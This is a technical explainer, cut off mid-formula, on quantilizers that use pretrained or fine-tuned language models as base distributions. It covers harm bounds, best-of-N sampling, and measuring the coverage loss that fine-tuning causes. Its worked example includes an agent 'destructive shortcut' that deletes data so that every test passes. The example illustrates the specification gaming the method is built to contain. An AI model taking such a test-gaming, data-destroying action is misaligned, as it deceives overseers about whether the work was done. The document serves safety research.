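# Coverage Loss When an Instruction-Tuned Model Is the Base Distribution of a Quantilizer

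## What a quantilizer takes from its base distribution

A quantilizer is an agent that picks its action at random from the best-scoring fraction, q, of the actions a trusted source would produce. This source is the base distribution, which gives each action a probability. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer ranks the possible actions by a utility score, keeps the top tenth of the base distribution's probability, and draws one action from that tenth. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed the design in a 2016 workshop paper as an alternative to agents that maximize utility.

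Her reason was that utility scores leave things out. MIRI's *New paper*, the institute's announcement of her work, gives the example of a maximizer that is tasked with winning money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash. A score with such gaps is a proxy utility. A maximizer returns whichever action has the highest proxy utility, however strange, and a very strange action with a very high score is often one whose score is wrong. A quantilizer can also return a strange action, but only about as often as the base distribution allows.

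Language models are natural candidates for the base distribution because anyone can sample actions from them as text, code or commands. The choice of model determines how much harm the quantilizer may do and which good actions (those both highly useful and harmless) it can find. Training a model to imitate example responses can make it less harmful on average, but it also often concentrates the model's probability on fewer actions. This can cause coverage loss, a fall in the probability of good actions, and a good action may become so rare that the quantilizer hardly ever returns it.

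### The definition, with a worked case

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states Taylor's definition for a finite list of actions. Write D(a) for the probability of action a under the base distribution and U(a) for its proxy utility. Sort the actions by U and go down the list from the top, adding up base probabilities until the total reaches q. The action at which this happens is the boundary action. The quantilizer returns each action with probability Q(a), where

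- Q(a) = D(a)/q for every action above the boundary,
- Q(a) = 1 − (total base probability above the boundary)/q for the boundary action,
- Q(a) = 0 for every action below it.

The middle line splits the boundary action. Usually only part of its probability fits inside the top fraction q, and the quantilizer uses that part and drops the rest. When several actions tie at the boundary, Carey allows any order among them, while *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) divides what remains of q among them in proportion to their base probabilities. The choice of rule can change which tied action the quantilizer returns, but not the average proxy utility.

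At q = 1, the quantilizer samples from the base distribution. As q shrinks towards zero, it turns into a maximizer that can choose only actions with nonzero probability under the base distribution.

An invented example shows the arithmetic. An agent asked to repair a failing program has four possible responses. A routine patch fixes the fault, and a good redesign also removes the cause of similar faults. A useless reply changes nothing. A destructive shortcut deletes the data on which the program fails, after which every test passes. The proxy utility depends on the tests, so it ranks the shortcut first. It does not include harm, which is measured on a separate scale from the value of the repair. The base distribution is a pretrained language model, trained only to predict text.

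| Action | Proxy utility | True value | Harm | Pretrained base | Quantilizer at q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive shortcut | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| Good redesign | 9 | 9 | 0 | 2% | 20% |
| Routine patch | 5 | 5 | 0 | 30% | 79% |
| Useless reply | 0 | 0 | 0 | 67.9% | 0% |

The top tenth contains 10 percentage points of base probability. The shortcut accounts for 0.1 and the redesign for 2, which leaves 7.9 for the patch. The patch has 30 points under the base, so it is the boundary action and is only partly included. Dividing each included share by 0.1 gives the quantilizer's probabilities in the last column, whereas a maximizer would always return the shortcut. The average true value rises from 1.68 under the base to 5.75 under the quantilizer. Expected harm, the average harm over the actions a distribution produces, rises from 0.001 to 0.01.

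### The bound on harm

In the example, expected harm grew by a factor of ten, which is 1/q, and no harm measure could have made it grow by more. The proof takes two lines:

1. For every action, Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. Above the boundary the two sides are equal, below it Q(a) is zero, and the boundary action gets only the part of D(a) that fits, divided by q.
2. Multiply both sides by the harm h(a) ≥ 0 and add over all actions: Σ Q(a)h(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)h(a).

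The left side of the second line is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the base's. A 0.1-quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most ten times its base's, and a 0.01-quantilizer's is at most a hundred times. This holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. The operator needs only a figure for the base's average harm to choose a q for which that average, multiplied by 1/q, stays within the harm limit, the largest expected harm the operator will accept.

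The argument requires that harm is never negative, since multiplying by a negative number would reverse the inequality in the second line. It also requires a known upper limit on the base's average harm, because ten times an unknown quantity doesn't give a usable limit. The Alignment Forum post *quantilal control for finite mdps* combines both conditions by assuming that harm, though unknown, is zero or greater for every action and averages at most 1 under the reference distribution.

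Carey's version of the assumption covers hidden benefits as well as hidden harms. He splits true performance into the explicit reward U and an implicit reward I that the designer failed to write down, and calls a set of demonstrations k-adequate if the average of I over them is at least −k. Under this assumption, a teacher may leave a requirement out of the instructions but must mostly respect it when demonstrating the task. If I is never positive, Carey's Theorem 5 guarantees that a quantilizer's average performance is at least its average explicit reward minus k/q. If I can be as high as a positive number c, this lower bound drops by another c(1 − q)/q.

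That extra term can be large. Suppose nine tenths of the base's probability lies on actions with a hidden benefit of 1, and the remaining tenth on actions with a hidden cost of 9. The hidden effects average out to zero, so the base looks harmless. But if the costly tenth also scores highest, a 0.1-quantilizer picks only from that tenth and loses 9 every time. According to MIRI, Taylor's paper notes the same weakness, that quantilizers do badly where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. To correct for this, an operator who estimates the base's expected harm should add up the damage without subtracting unrelated benefits, even though this makes every base look worse.

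Carey's Theorem 6 compares quantilizing with other ways of mixing imitation and optimization. For any strategy that uses only actions the base can produce, let 1/q be the largest factor by which it raises an action's probability. An adversary who concentrates the hidden harm on that action can hold the strategy to a guarantee no better than the q-quantilizer's (part a). So when hidden gains are limited and hidden losses are not, quantilizing gives the best available guarantee for a given amount of deviation from the base. If hidden losses are limited and hidden gains are not, either pure imitation or pure optimization has the better guarantee. If neither is limited, only imitation has any guarantee.

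Theorem 6b concerns actions with zero base probability. Suppose a strategy sometimes takes such an action, which has harm m, while every other action has harm zero. The base's expected harm is then zero for any m, but the strategy's expected harm grows with m without limit. Evidence about the base's behaviour cannot rule this out, because that behaviour never includes the action. A quantilizer satisfies the theorem because its probability of taking an action is at most the base probability divided by q, which is zero for these actions. For the same reason, it never takes an excellent action that the base lacks. An operator who adds such an action by hand has created a new base distribution and needs a new estimate of that distribution's expected harm.

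Language models rarely give an action a probability of exactly zero, but an action with positive probability can still lie outside the effective support, which is the set of actions likely enough to appear in a feasible number of samples.

The bound limits harm and does not promise an improvement over the base. Carey tested quantilizers on modified versions of Mountain Car, Hopper and the Atari game Video Pinball, which are standard control tasks. For each task he collected between 380 and 3,835 demonstrations from human players, trained networks to imitate the highest-scoring ones, and compared the results with plain imitation and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the proxy. The quantilizers beat the maximizing agent in every task, because it reached a high proxy score but performed poorly by the true measure. Compared with plain imitation, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 was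 clearly better in Hopper, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse in Mountain Car and in Video Pinball, the only task to which the guarantee applied. Carey points out that his quantilizers had only samples from the base and only approximated the distribution Q, two sources of error that the theorems leave out. A quantilizer built on a language model also has only samples from the base.

### Best-of-N sampling obeys the same bound

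Best-of-N sampling draws N responses from a model and returns the one with the highest score. It is much more common than quantilization, and most of the evidence about coverage comes from it and other forms of repeated sampling. No published experiment appears to have compared a quantilizer on a pretrained model with one on the model's fine-tuned version, so applying the existing evidence to quantilizers requires an exact account of how quantilization relates to best-of-N.

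A slightly more general procedure draws N actions from the base and returns one at random from the best k. On average, action a appears N·D(a) times among the draws, and the procedure returns any particular draw with probability at most 1/k. The chance of returning a is therefore at most (N/k)·D(a). Best-of-N is the case k = 1, so it makes no action more than N times as likely as the base does, and the second line of the earlier proof applies unchanged with q = 1/N. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) uses the same limit on the density ratio to bound the effect of reward-model errors on best-of-N.

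The two methods still produce different distributions. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives the exact probabilities for best-of-n when no two responses have the same score. Let F(a) be the chance that one draw from the base scores no higher than a, and F⁻(a) the chance that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-n returns a with probability F(a)ⁿ − F⁻(a)ⁿ. For the repair example with n = 10, the formula gives 1.0% for the shortcut, 18.1% for the redesign, 78.8% for the patch and 2.1% for the useless reply. These are close to the quantilizer's figures, but best-of-10 has no sharp cut-off, so it occasionally returns a useless reply because all ten draws were useless.

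The factor N is an upper bound, and common actions stay far below it. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Best-of-n returns the good one with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ, which is less than double its original probability for every n. Only rare actions come near the factor N, such as the shortcut in the repair example or any good action that fine-tuning has made rare.

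Sriraman and Block also derive the quantilizer from a different starting point. They look for the policy that maximizes the proxy reward minus a penalty on any probability above M times the reference model's. When the penalty weight equals the largest possible reward, the solution is to sample from the reference model and keep only responses in the top 1/M by score, which is a quantilizer with q = 1/M. To approximate it, they draw N responses and return a random one from the best N/M, rounded up. With M = 10 and N = 1,000, they return one of the best 100. The resulting distribution is within 1/N of the true quantilizer in total variation, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event.

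In best-of-N sampling, each extra sample strengthens the optimization and loosens the harm bound. With M fixed, extra samples only make the approximation to the quantilizer more accurate, and the harm bound stays at a factor of M.

### Whole actions and single tokens

The bound applies to one choice from the base distribution. MIRI reports that Taylor found ordinary quantilizers to behave poorly in repeated games. This is because each choice at q = 0.1 can make an action up to 10 times likelier than under the base, so two independent choices can make a particular pair up to 100 times likelier. Total expected harm still rises by at most a factor of 10 if each action does separate damage, but it can rise by a factor of 100 if the damage comes from the combination, as when one command turns off backups and a later one deletes files. To keep the original bound, an operator has to treat the whole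 sequence as a single action, score it and quantilize once.

This problem is especially severe for language models, because they write a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For the program repair, the action is the complete repair. If a procedure instead kept the best tenth of the tokens at every step, its bound would be 10^n for a repair of n tokens.

Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, is easy to confuse with top-q selection. At each step, it keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches p, then samples from them. It ranks tokens by the model's own probabilities, not by utility. Its effect on rare actions is nearly the opposite of a quantilizer's. Applied to the four whole repairs with p = 0.9, the top-p rule would keep the useless reply and the patch, and discard the redesign and the shortcut.

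Many systems use top-p sampling by default, and a quantilizer that samples this way has the truncated model as its base. Truncation can raise the probability of each remaining token by a factor of up to 1/p, so at p = 0.9 the probability of a 100-token response can rise by a factor of up to about 38,000. The 1/q bound still holds relative to the truncated model, but an estimate of harm made with different sampling settings does not carry over. The same applies to temperature, which sharpens or flattens the token probabilities.

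### Supervised fine-tuning and the choice of base

The discussion so far assumes a trustworthy base distribution. One possible base, in MIRI's account of Taylor's paper, gives each action the probability that a person would choose it. *Embedded Agency*, a 2019 survey of problems in the theory of agents, raises the questions of where trusted distributions come from and how to estimate their expected error. It also describes a quantilizer's strength setting as a knob that will "seemingly improve performance, while increasing risk, until (possibly sudden) failure".

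A language model comes close to this in two stages. In pretraining, developers train it to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The pretrained model can continue a document in the manner of almost anyone who might have written it, including careless or malicious writers. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train it further on example responses to instructions, usually ones that people have written or checked. Each training step raises the probability of the example's tokens. The SFT checkpoint is the model saved at the end of this stage, before any training on preferences or rewards.

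The SFT checkpoint is an attractive base for a quantilizer. It attempts the task instead of continuing the text, and its training examples come from people who were trying to be helpful and careful, so its average harm may well be lower than the pretrained model's. It also hasn't yet been trained to raise a reward score, and such training could have made actions that exploit errors in the score more common. Related methods already start from similar models. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that when reinforcement learning includes a penalty for drift from a reference model, the reference is typically an instruction-tuned language model.

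However, training on careful demonstrators does not guarantee a careful imitator. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies a base that makes ideal Bayesian predictions of what a trusted person would do. In an unfamiliar situation, this predictor cannot rule out actions the person would never take, so it gives them some probability, which an agent optimizing on top of it can exploit. The paper analyzes agents penalized for their average divergence from the base, and that penalty does not limit how much likelier a single action can become. A quantilizer does have such a limit, but it is a multiple of the imitator's probabilities. If the demonstrators never take a destructive shortcut and the imitator takes it once in a thousand attempts, a 0.1-quantilizer may take it once in a hundred. The operator therefore has to estimate harm from the model's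 own samples, not from the quality of the demonstrations.

The labels "instruct" and "chat" can also be misleading, because most models released under them have had further training after SFT, on human preferences, reward scores or both. Cohen and colleagues even describe all current cutting-edge language models as reinforcement learning agents held close to a predictive base. Such a model can still serve as the base of a quantilizer, with the same factor of 1/q, but the factor then multiplies the model's harm after the extra training. A harm estimate for the SFT checkpoint is weak evidence about the later model, so an operator approving a base needs to know which of the two it is.

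In the repair example, suppose the SFT checkpoint gives the routine patch 99%, the good redesign 0.1%, the useless reply 0.899% and the destructive shortcut 0.001%. Compared with the pretrained model, it produces a working repair far more often and the shortcut a hundred times less often, but it also produces the redesign, the best of the four outputs, twenty times less often.

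## Working out which good actions the base can reach

Whether a quantilizer can still find the redesign depends on the redesign's base probability, on q, on the number of samples and on which other actions score well. An operator can work this out with a few short formulas, after deciding what counts as one action and which actions count as good.

### The unit and the good set

A language model assigns probabilities to single tokens, to complete responses and, for an agent, to whole sequences of commands. The harm bound applies to one draw of whatever the quantilizer ranks, so the probability of a good action has to refer to the same unit. In his control tasks, Carey treated a complete policy (a rule for acting throughout an episode) as one action and scored it by its total reward. The post *quantilal control for finite mdps* also quantilizes over whole policies, for decision problems with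 finitely many states, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for doing so. A language model agent has far too many states for this algorithm, so its operator usually has to sample complete attempts.

Longer units make good actions rarer. If a good plan needs five decisions and the base gets each one right 30% of the time, it produces the whole plan 0.24% of the time. If fine-tuning halves the chance of getting each decision right, the plan becomes 32 times rarer.

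Which of two bases has better coverage can depend on the choice of good set. If the operator of the repair agent counts any harmless working repair as good, fine-tuning raises coverage from 32% under the pretrained model to 99.1% under the SFT checkpoint. If only the redesign counts as good, fine-tuning lowers coverage from 2% to 0.1%. A pass rate on the program's tests would show the improvement but not the drop.

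The good set also has to include every wording of a good action. If each token has a probability of 50%, a particular 100-token response comes up about once in 10^30 draws, but a model can write the same redesign in an enormous number of ways. Below, g is the total base probability of all good actions on one task.

### Effective support

At each step, a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. An exponential is never zero, so every token keeps some probability. *Sparse Text Generation* (2020) calls such a distribution dense. Both the pretrained model and the SFT checkpoint therefore give every finite string a positive probability, however rare fine-tuning has made it.

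*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) defines a question as accessible at resolution ε if the model's chance of a verified success on it exceeds ε under the temperature and truncation settings in use. With n independent samples, a success of probability s appears at least once with probability 1 − (1 − s)^n. For large n, this is about 63% when s = 1/n, 95% when s = 3/n and 10% when s = 1/(10n). The effective support for n samples therefore extends down to probabilities of roughly 1/n, without a sharp cutoff.

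Which of two models has the larger effective support can depend on the number of samples, n. Wu and colleagues compared a small reasoning model before and after long reinforcement learning. On a leg-counting task, the trained model solved 28% of the questions in one attempt, while the original solved 4%. With 1,024 attempts per question, the trained model solved only 30%, while the original solved 40%. Reinforcement learning differs from SFT, but the arithmetic of sampling is the same for models trained either way.

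Truncation gives some tokens a probability of exactly zero. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens at each step, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1 and gives all other tokens zero, as the formula in *A Non-monotonic Self-terminating Language Model* (2022) shows. Top-p sampling likewise gives zero to every token outside the set it keeps, called the nucleus. *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (2020) calls such methods incomplete because they consider only part of the vocabulary at each step.

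At the same value of p, top-p sampling excludes more tokens from a narrowed model. Suppose a redesign must open with a token that has a probability of 2% under the pretrained model. If the more probable tokens add up to 80%, top-p sampling with p = 0.9 keeps it. Under the SFT checkpoint, the token that opens the patch has a probability of 99% and is the only token in the nucleus, so the redesign has a probability of exactly zero. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), a confident model's nucleus sometimes holds just one or two tokens. Top-k sampling with k = 50 would keep the redesign's opening token in both models, provided it ranks among the top 50 in each.

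*Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) explains that applying temperature before or after truncation changes which tokens top-p keeps, but not which ones top-k keeps. Suppose the four repairs open with four different tokens that have the SFT probabilities given earlier. With p = 0.98, top-p keeps only the patch's token if truncation comes first. If a temperature of 2 is applied first, the probability of the patch's token falls to 88% and top-p keeps three tokens, including the redesign's. An operator therefore needs to know the order as well as the settings.

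The sampler produces these zeros without changing the model's trained probabilities. Sampling from the full distribution at temperature 1 removes the zeros, but it also changes the base and so requires a new harm estimate. If the redesign is still rare under those settings, its trained probability is low.

### The chance of returning a good action

Suppose that the good actions have higher proxy utility than all others. The quantilizer then fills its top fraction q with them first. If g is no larger than q, all of their probability fits, and dividing by q gives g/q. If g is larger than q, good actions fill the whole fraction. The chance of returning a good action is therefore

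min(1, g/q).

If other actions with a total base probability of b rank above the good ones, only q − b remains for the good actions, and the chance of choosing one becomes max(0, min(g, q − b))/q. In the repair example, the destructive shortcut ranks first, but it is so rare under either base that it leaves room for the redesign. If an overrated action ranked above the redesign and had a base probability of 10% or more, a 0.1-quantilizer would never choose the redesign.

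For sampling, the calculation starts from failure. One draw misses the good actions with probability 1 − g, and N independent draws all miss with probability (1 − g)^N. The chance that at least one good action appears is

1 − (1 − g)^N.

Best-of-N returns a good action with this probability if the good actions rank first.

| The redesign in the repair example | Pretrained model | SFT checkpoint |
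|---|---|---|
| Base probability g | 2% | 0.1% |
| Returned by a quantilizer at q = 0.1 | 20% | 1% |
| Appears in 10 draws | 18% | 1% |
| Appears in 1,000 draws | nearly 100% | 63% |
| Draws needed for a 95% chance of appearing | 149 | 2,995 |

The redesign has a 63% chance of appearing in 1,000 samples, so it is still within the SFT checkpoint's effective support at that sample size. Best-of-1,000 would return it almost that often, but a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would return it only 1% of the time. If the quantilizer draws 1,000 responses and returns a random one of the best 100, the draws include one redesign on average, and each redesign has a 1 in 100 chance of being returned. Drawing more responses with q fixed does not raise the 1%. To raise it to 20%, the operator would have to lower q to 0.005, which loosens the limit on expected harm from 10 to 200 times the base's.

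In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measure a base by its response coverage, the average of 1/g over tasks, where g counts only the highest-reward responses. For a single task, 1/g is the expected number of draws needed to get one such response. For the redesign, that is 50 draws from the pretrained model and 1,000 from the SFT checkpoint. They show that the probability that best-of-N fails to return an optimal response is at most the response coverage divided by N.

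When tasks differ in difficulty, it matters whether g or 1/g is averaged. If g is 50% on half the tasks and 0.1% on the other half, the average of g is about 25%, which suggests that four draws are enough. The average of 1/g is 501, because the hard tasks dominate it. An operator who has only an average success rate cannot tell this base from one with g = 25% on every task.

### When one action dominates

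In the example, the redesign became rare because the patch became very common, and a very common action constrains a quantilizer however low it scores. Suppose an action has base probability m. All other actions together have 1 − m. Even if every one of them ranks higher, they can fill only 1 − m of the top fraction q. When q is larger than that, the common action fills the rest, so its share of the quantilizer's output is at least

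(q − (1 − m))/q.

With m = 0.99 and q = 0.1, the common action's minimum share of the output is 0.09/0.1, or 90%. Its share is this low only when it ranks last. In the repair example, only the redesign and the shortcut rank above the patch, so the patch makes up 98.99% of the output.

This argument also holds for a set of strings taken together, such as all wordings of the patch or all refusals. If a model declines a certain request 99% of the time, a 0.1-quantilizer built on it will decline at least 90% of the time, even if the proxy utility ranks refusals last.

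The minimum falls to 50% at q = 0.02 and to zero at q = 0.01, where the other actions can fill the whole top fraction. Best-of-N similarly has to return the common action whenever all N draws produce it, which happens with probability m^N. For m = 0.99, this probability is 90% with 10 draws and drops below half only at 69 draws. Dominance does no harm when the common action is also the best one, as with the right answer to a sum, but it causes a loss on tasks where the common action is only acceptable.

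### The coverage profile

A single number g treats all good actions alike. If the operator counts both the patch and the redesign as good, g is 99.1% under the SFT checkpoint, which conceals the near-disappearance of the redesign. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, use a measure that would show it. They compare the model with a comparator, a distribution whose results one would like to match. Writing P(a) for the comparator's probability of response a and D(a) for the model's, the coverage profile at scale N is

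Cov_N = the probability, when a is drawn from P, that P(a)/D(a) ≥ N,

averaged over tasks. It is the share of the comparator's output that the model makes at least N times rarer. A small value means good coverage, whereas for g a large value does.

If the comparator is the whole pretrained model, the SFT checkpoint's profile at N = 20 is 70%. That looks terrible, but nearly all of the lost coverage is of useless replies. *TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem in its theoretical analysis by taking the model as it was before fine-tuning, discarding every response that earns no reward and rescaling the probabilities of the rest.

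For the two good repairs, this gives a comparator that returns the patch 93.75% of the time and the redesign 6.25% of the time. The SFT checkpoint returns the patch slightly more often than the comparator does, but returns the redesign 62.5 times less often. Its coverage profile is therefore 6.25% at every N from 1 to 62.5 and zero for larger N.

The usual way to compare two distributions is the KL divergence, the average of the logarithm of P(a)/D(a) over the comparator's output. As Chen and colleagues point out, the coverage profile describes the whole spread of this ratio, while the KL divergence gives only the mean of its logarithm. The mean can miss a severe loss in a small part of the distribution. The SFT checkpoint's KL divergence from the comparator is 0.21, using natural logarithms. A hypothetical model that returns the patch 76.2% of the time, the redesign 5.1% and a useless reply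 18.7% has the same KL divergence, but each good repair is only 1.23 times rarer than under the comparator. This model has a 41% chance of producing the redesign in 10 draws, against 1% for the SFT checkpoint.

Chen and colleagues prove that the coverage profile, Cov_N, is at most the KL divergence divided by log(N/e), for N of at least e (about 2.72). For the SFT checkpoint at N = 62.5, this limit is 6.6%, close to the true 6.25%. The limit becomes useless for long responses because the divergence generally grows with length. At 0.01 per token, a 1,000-token response has a total divergence of 10, and guaranteeing a profile below 10% would require N to exceed 10^43.

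The profile is closely tied to the success of best-of-N, in both directions:

- If Cov_M is at most one half, then 2M·log(1/ε) draws are enough for best-of-N to come within Cov_M + ε of the comparator's average reward. For M = 10 and ε = 0.05, this takes 60 draws.
- For any N of at least 2, some reward function exists under which best-of-N falls short of the comparator by at least half of Cov_2N.

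The proof of the second result uses a worst-case reward, which credits only responses that are at least 2N times less likely under the model than under the comparator. Drawing N samples multiplies the probability of getting such a response by at most N, so it reaches at most half the comparator's probability. A quantilizer with q = 1/N also multiplies probabilities by at most N, so the same proof applies to it. The first result applies less directly, because a quantilizer returns a random action from its top fraction rather than the best one it finds.

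Chen and colleagues also tested whether training that reduces KL divergence can damage coverage. They trained a small transformer to find paths through graphs, then fine-tuned it on a 90-to-10 mixture of two kinds of graph. Each kind had its own rule for choosing among four valid paths, and the model could not tell the two kinds apart. The divergence from the fine-tuning data fell throughout, but coverage was best partway through, when the model handled both kinds equally well, and worsened as it specialized in the common kind. A model that splits its probability evenly between the two rules gives each correct path half the probability it should have. A 90-to-10 split fits the data better on average, but gives the correct path on the less common graphs only a tenth of the probability it should have. They designed the task to produce this conflict, so the experiment shows that it can happen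 but not how often it happens in ordinary fine-tuning.

The model's coverage depends on its demonstrations. Chen and colleagues show that coverage of one comparator carries over to another, with some loss. Suppose that one demonstration in ten is a redesign, and that 1% of the demonstrations' probability is on responses at least N/10 times rarer under the model than in the demonstrations. Then at most about 10% of the redesigns are out of reach at scale N. If the demonstrators never redesign anything, there is no such guarantee, even if the model imitates them perfectly.

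In general nobody can compute the profile, because the distribution behind the training data is unknown. But an operator with access to both models' probabilities can estimate how often the pretrained model produces a good response, then sample from that model, keep the good responses and compare each one's probability under the two models. These probability ratios apply to exact strings, so an SFT checkpoint that has learned to describe the same redesign in a different style will look worse than it is. Malladi and colleagues use pass@k at large k as a practical proxy, and this measure counts a success in any wording.

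### Coverage and errors in the proxy utility

The formulas for reach assumed that good actions rank near the top. Proxy utilities contain errors, and rarity makes an error on a good action harder to detect. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper with the same lead author as the work on response coverage, the central quantity is the coverage coefficient:

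C = the average of P(a)/D(a), when a is drawn from the comparator P.

If the comparator is the base restricted to the good actions, C equals 1/g. This comparator has P(a) = D(a)/g for every good action and P(a) = 0 for the rest, so the ratio P(a)/D(a) is 1/g for every action it can return, and the average ratio is also 1/g. In the repair example, with only the redesign counted as good, C is 50 for the pretrained model and 1,000 for the SFT checkpoint. For any other comparator that returns only good actions, C is at least 1/g.

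Huang and colleagues measure the error of a proxy by its mean squared difference from the true utility, ε², averaged over the base's own responses. They prove that for any base, any selection method and any C* from 16 up to the largest coefficient possible for that base, there is a true utility, a proxy with error ε² and a comparator with a coefficient of at most C* for which the method falls short of the comparator by at least

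¼ · √(C* · ε²).

A simpler calculation explains the square root. If the proxy is wrong by e on the good actions and right everywhere else, its mean squared error is g·e². An operator who knows only that the root-mean-square error is ε therefore cannot rule out an error of ε/√g = ε·√C on the good actions.

Dividing the utilities in the repair example by 10 puts them on a scale from 0 to 1, with the redesign worth 0.9 and the patch 0.5. Suppose the proxy's root-mean-square error on responses other than the shortcut is 0.02. Under the pretrained model, its error on the redesign can be at most 0.14, which is too small to put the redesign below the patch. Under the SFT checkpoint, the error can be as large as 0.63, so the proxy could rank the redesign below the patch, and a 0.1-quantilizer would then never return it. Huang and colleagues' lower bound, with C* equal to 1/g, gives worst-case losses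 of 0.035 for the pretrained model and 0.158 for the SFT checkpoint.

Quantilizers also have a guarantee in the other direction. A quantilizer multiplies no probability by more than 1/q, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality its average proxy error is at most ε/√q. With q = g, its proxy utility is at least that of the base restricted to the good actions, because no distribution under the same cap has more. The average proxy error of each distribution is at most ε/√g, so the quantilizer's true utility is at most 2ε/√g below that of the restricted base. In the example, this bound is 0.28 for the pretrained model and 1.26 for the SFT checkpoint, where it guarantees nothing because utility ranges from 0 to 1.

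Drawing more samples does not solve the problem. In Huang and colleagues' analysis of best-of-N, one source of loss shrinks as N grows, because a good response is more likely to appear. Another grows in proportion to √N, because the selected response is more likely to be one the proxy overrates. Finding the redesign reliably takes about 20 times as many draws from the SFT checkpoint as from the pretrained model, which makes the second term about 4.5 times larger. In their experiments on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell as N increased. They also give a sampling algorithm that keeps the loss within a constant multiple of √(C·ε²). No method can do better in the worst case, so changing the selection rule cannot remove the dependence on coverage.

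These comparisons hold ε fixed, but an operator should not assume it is the same for both bases. ε is an average over the base's own responses, and the SFT checkpoint's responses are nearly all patches. A proxy that undervalues the redesign by 0.5 and makes no other mistake has a root-mean-square error of 0.071 under the pretrained model and 0.016 under the SFT checkpoint. Testing on samples from the SFT checkpoint therefore makes the same proxy look more than four times as accurate. To find the mistake, an operator has to score redesigns directly, taking them from the pretrained model or from people if the SFT checkpoint produces too few.

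## Measuring how many good actions were lost

The repair example assumed that the operator knows every action's probability. In practice, the operator must estimate how probable the good actions are under each of the two models, using a limited number of samples. Published measurements come from studies of repeated sampling and output diversity, not of quantilizers, and most measure something slightly different from the probability of good actions, so an operator who relies on them needs to know what each measure leaves out.

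### A procedure for comparing two bases

An operator can compare a pretrained model with its SFT checkpoint in six steps:

1. Choose tasks like those the quantilizer will face, and fix the prompts, temperature and truncation it will use.
2. Draw the same number of complete actions, n, from each model on each task.
3. Pool the outputs, hide which model produced them, and group those that would have the same effect.
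4. Judge each group's usefulness and harm separately, and mark the good groups.
5. Draw a fresh batch of n actions from each model, sort them into the groups, and judge any new groups.
6. Divide the number of good actions in the fresh batch by n to estimate g, add an interval, and compare the models task by task.

The sampling budgets have to be equal because a larger sample reveals more distinct actions from any model. The prompts can differ. An SFT checkpoint can take a bare instruction, but a pretrained model may continue it with more instructions unless the prompt includes a few solved examples. A badly prompted pretrained model produces few good actions, which hides any loss from fine-tuning.

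Grouping is the hardest step. With groups that are too fine, a hundred wordings of one redesign look like a hundred actions, while groups that are too coarse put the redesign and the patch together as "working repair". Grouping at two levels can help. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, sorted solutions to math problems once by final answer and once by the sequence of arithmetic operations. Actions in the same group can differ in harm, so the operator should inspect several of them.

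The fresh batch prevents a selection error. Suppose each of 100 good actions has a probability of 0.1% under both models. In 1,000 draws, the pretrained model produces about 63 of them at least once, and those 63 appear an average of 1.58 times each. In 1,000 draws from the SFT checkpoint, the same 63 actions appear an average of once each. An operator who used the same pretrained sample to list the good actions and to count them would therefore measure a 37% loss, even though both models are equally likely to produce each action.

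### How much a count of zero allows

A good action may never appear in the SFT checkpoint's sample. The largest probability p that the data do not rule out at 95% confidence is the one for which (1 − p)^n, the chance of n misses, equals 0.05. Since log(0.05) is about −3 and log(1 − p) is about −p for small p, the limit is

p ≈ 3/n.

In 1,000 draws, the pretrained model produces about 20 redesigns. If it produces exactly 20, the 95% Wilson interval for the probability of a redesign runs from 1.3% to 3.1%. The SFT checkpoint has a 37% chance of producing none. If it produces none, the operator can conclude only that its probability of a redesign is below 0.3%. Together, these results show that the redesign has become at least about four times rarer, although it is actually 20 times rarer. To estimate a probability of 0.1% to within half its value, the operator needs about 16 redesigns, and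 therefore about 16,000 draws.

Smaller samples are enough for some decisions. If the operator wants a quantilizer with q = 0.1 to return a redesign at least 20% of the time, the redesign needs a base probability of at least 2%, and 150 draws with no redesign are enough to rule out a probability that high. Published studies commonly use 16 draws, but an action absent from all 16 could still have a base probability of 17%, which is enough to fill the quantilizer's top tenth.

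Pooling tasks tightens the upper limit only on the average probability of a good action across tasks. If no good action appears in 30 draws on each of 100 tasks, that average is below 0.1%, but the probability on any single task could still be nearly 10%.

An operator can use a paired bootstrap to put an interval on the average change between two models. The operator draws a new set of tasks at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, computes the difference between the models on those tasks, and repeats this many times. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) applies this method to a fine-tuning technique designed to improve coverage. The technique raised pass@100, the chance that at least one of 100 samples is correct, by 7.9 to 12.3 percentage points over the base model, depending on its settings, and the intervals excluded zero on all three benchmarks. Fine-tuning does not always reduce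 coverage, so an operator has to measure the change in each case.

### Pass@k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k samples is correct, usually averaged over a set of problems. If a model produces c correct answers in n samples on a problem, the standard estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

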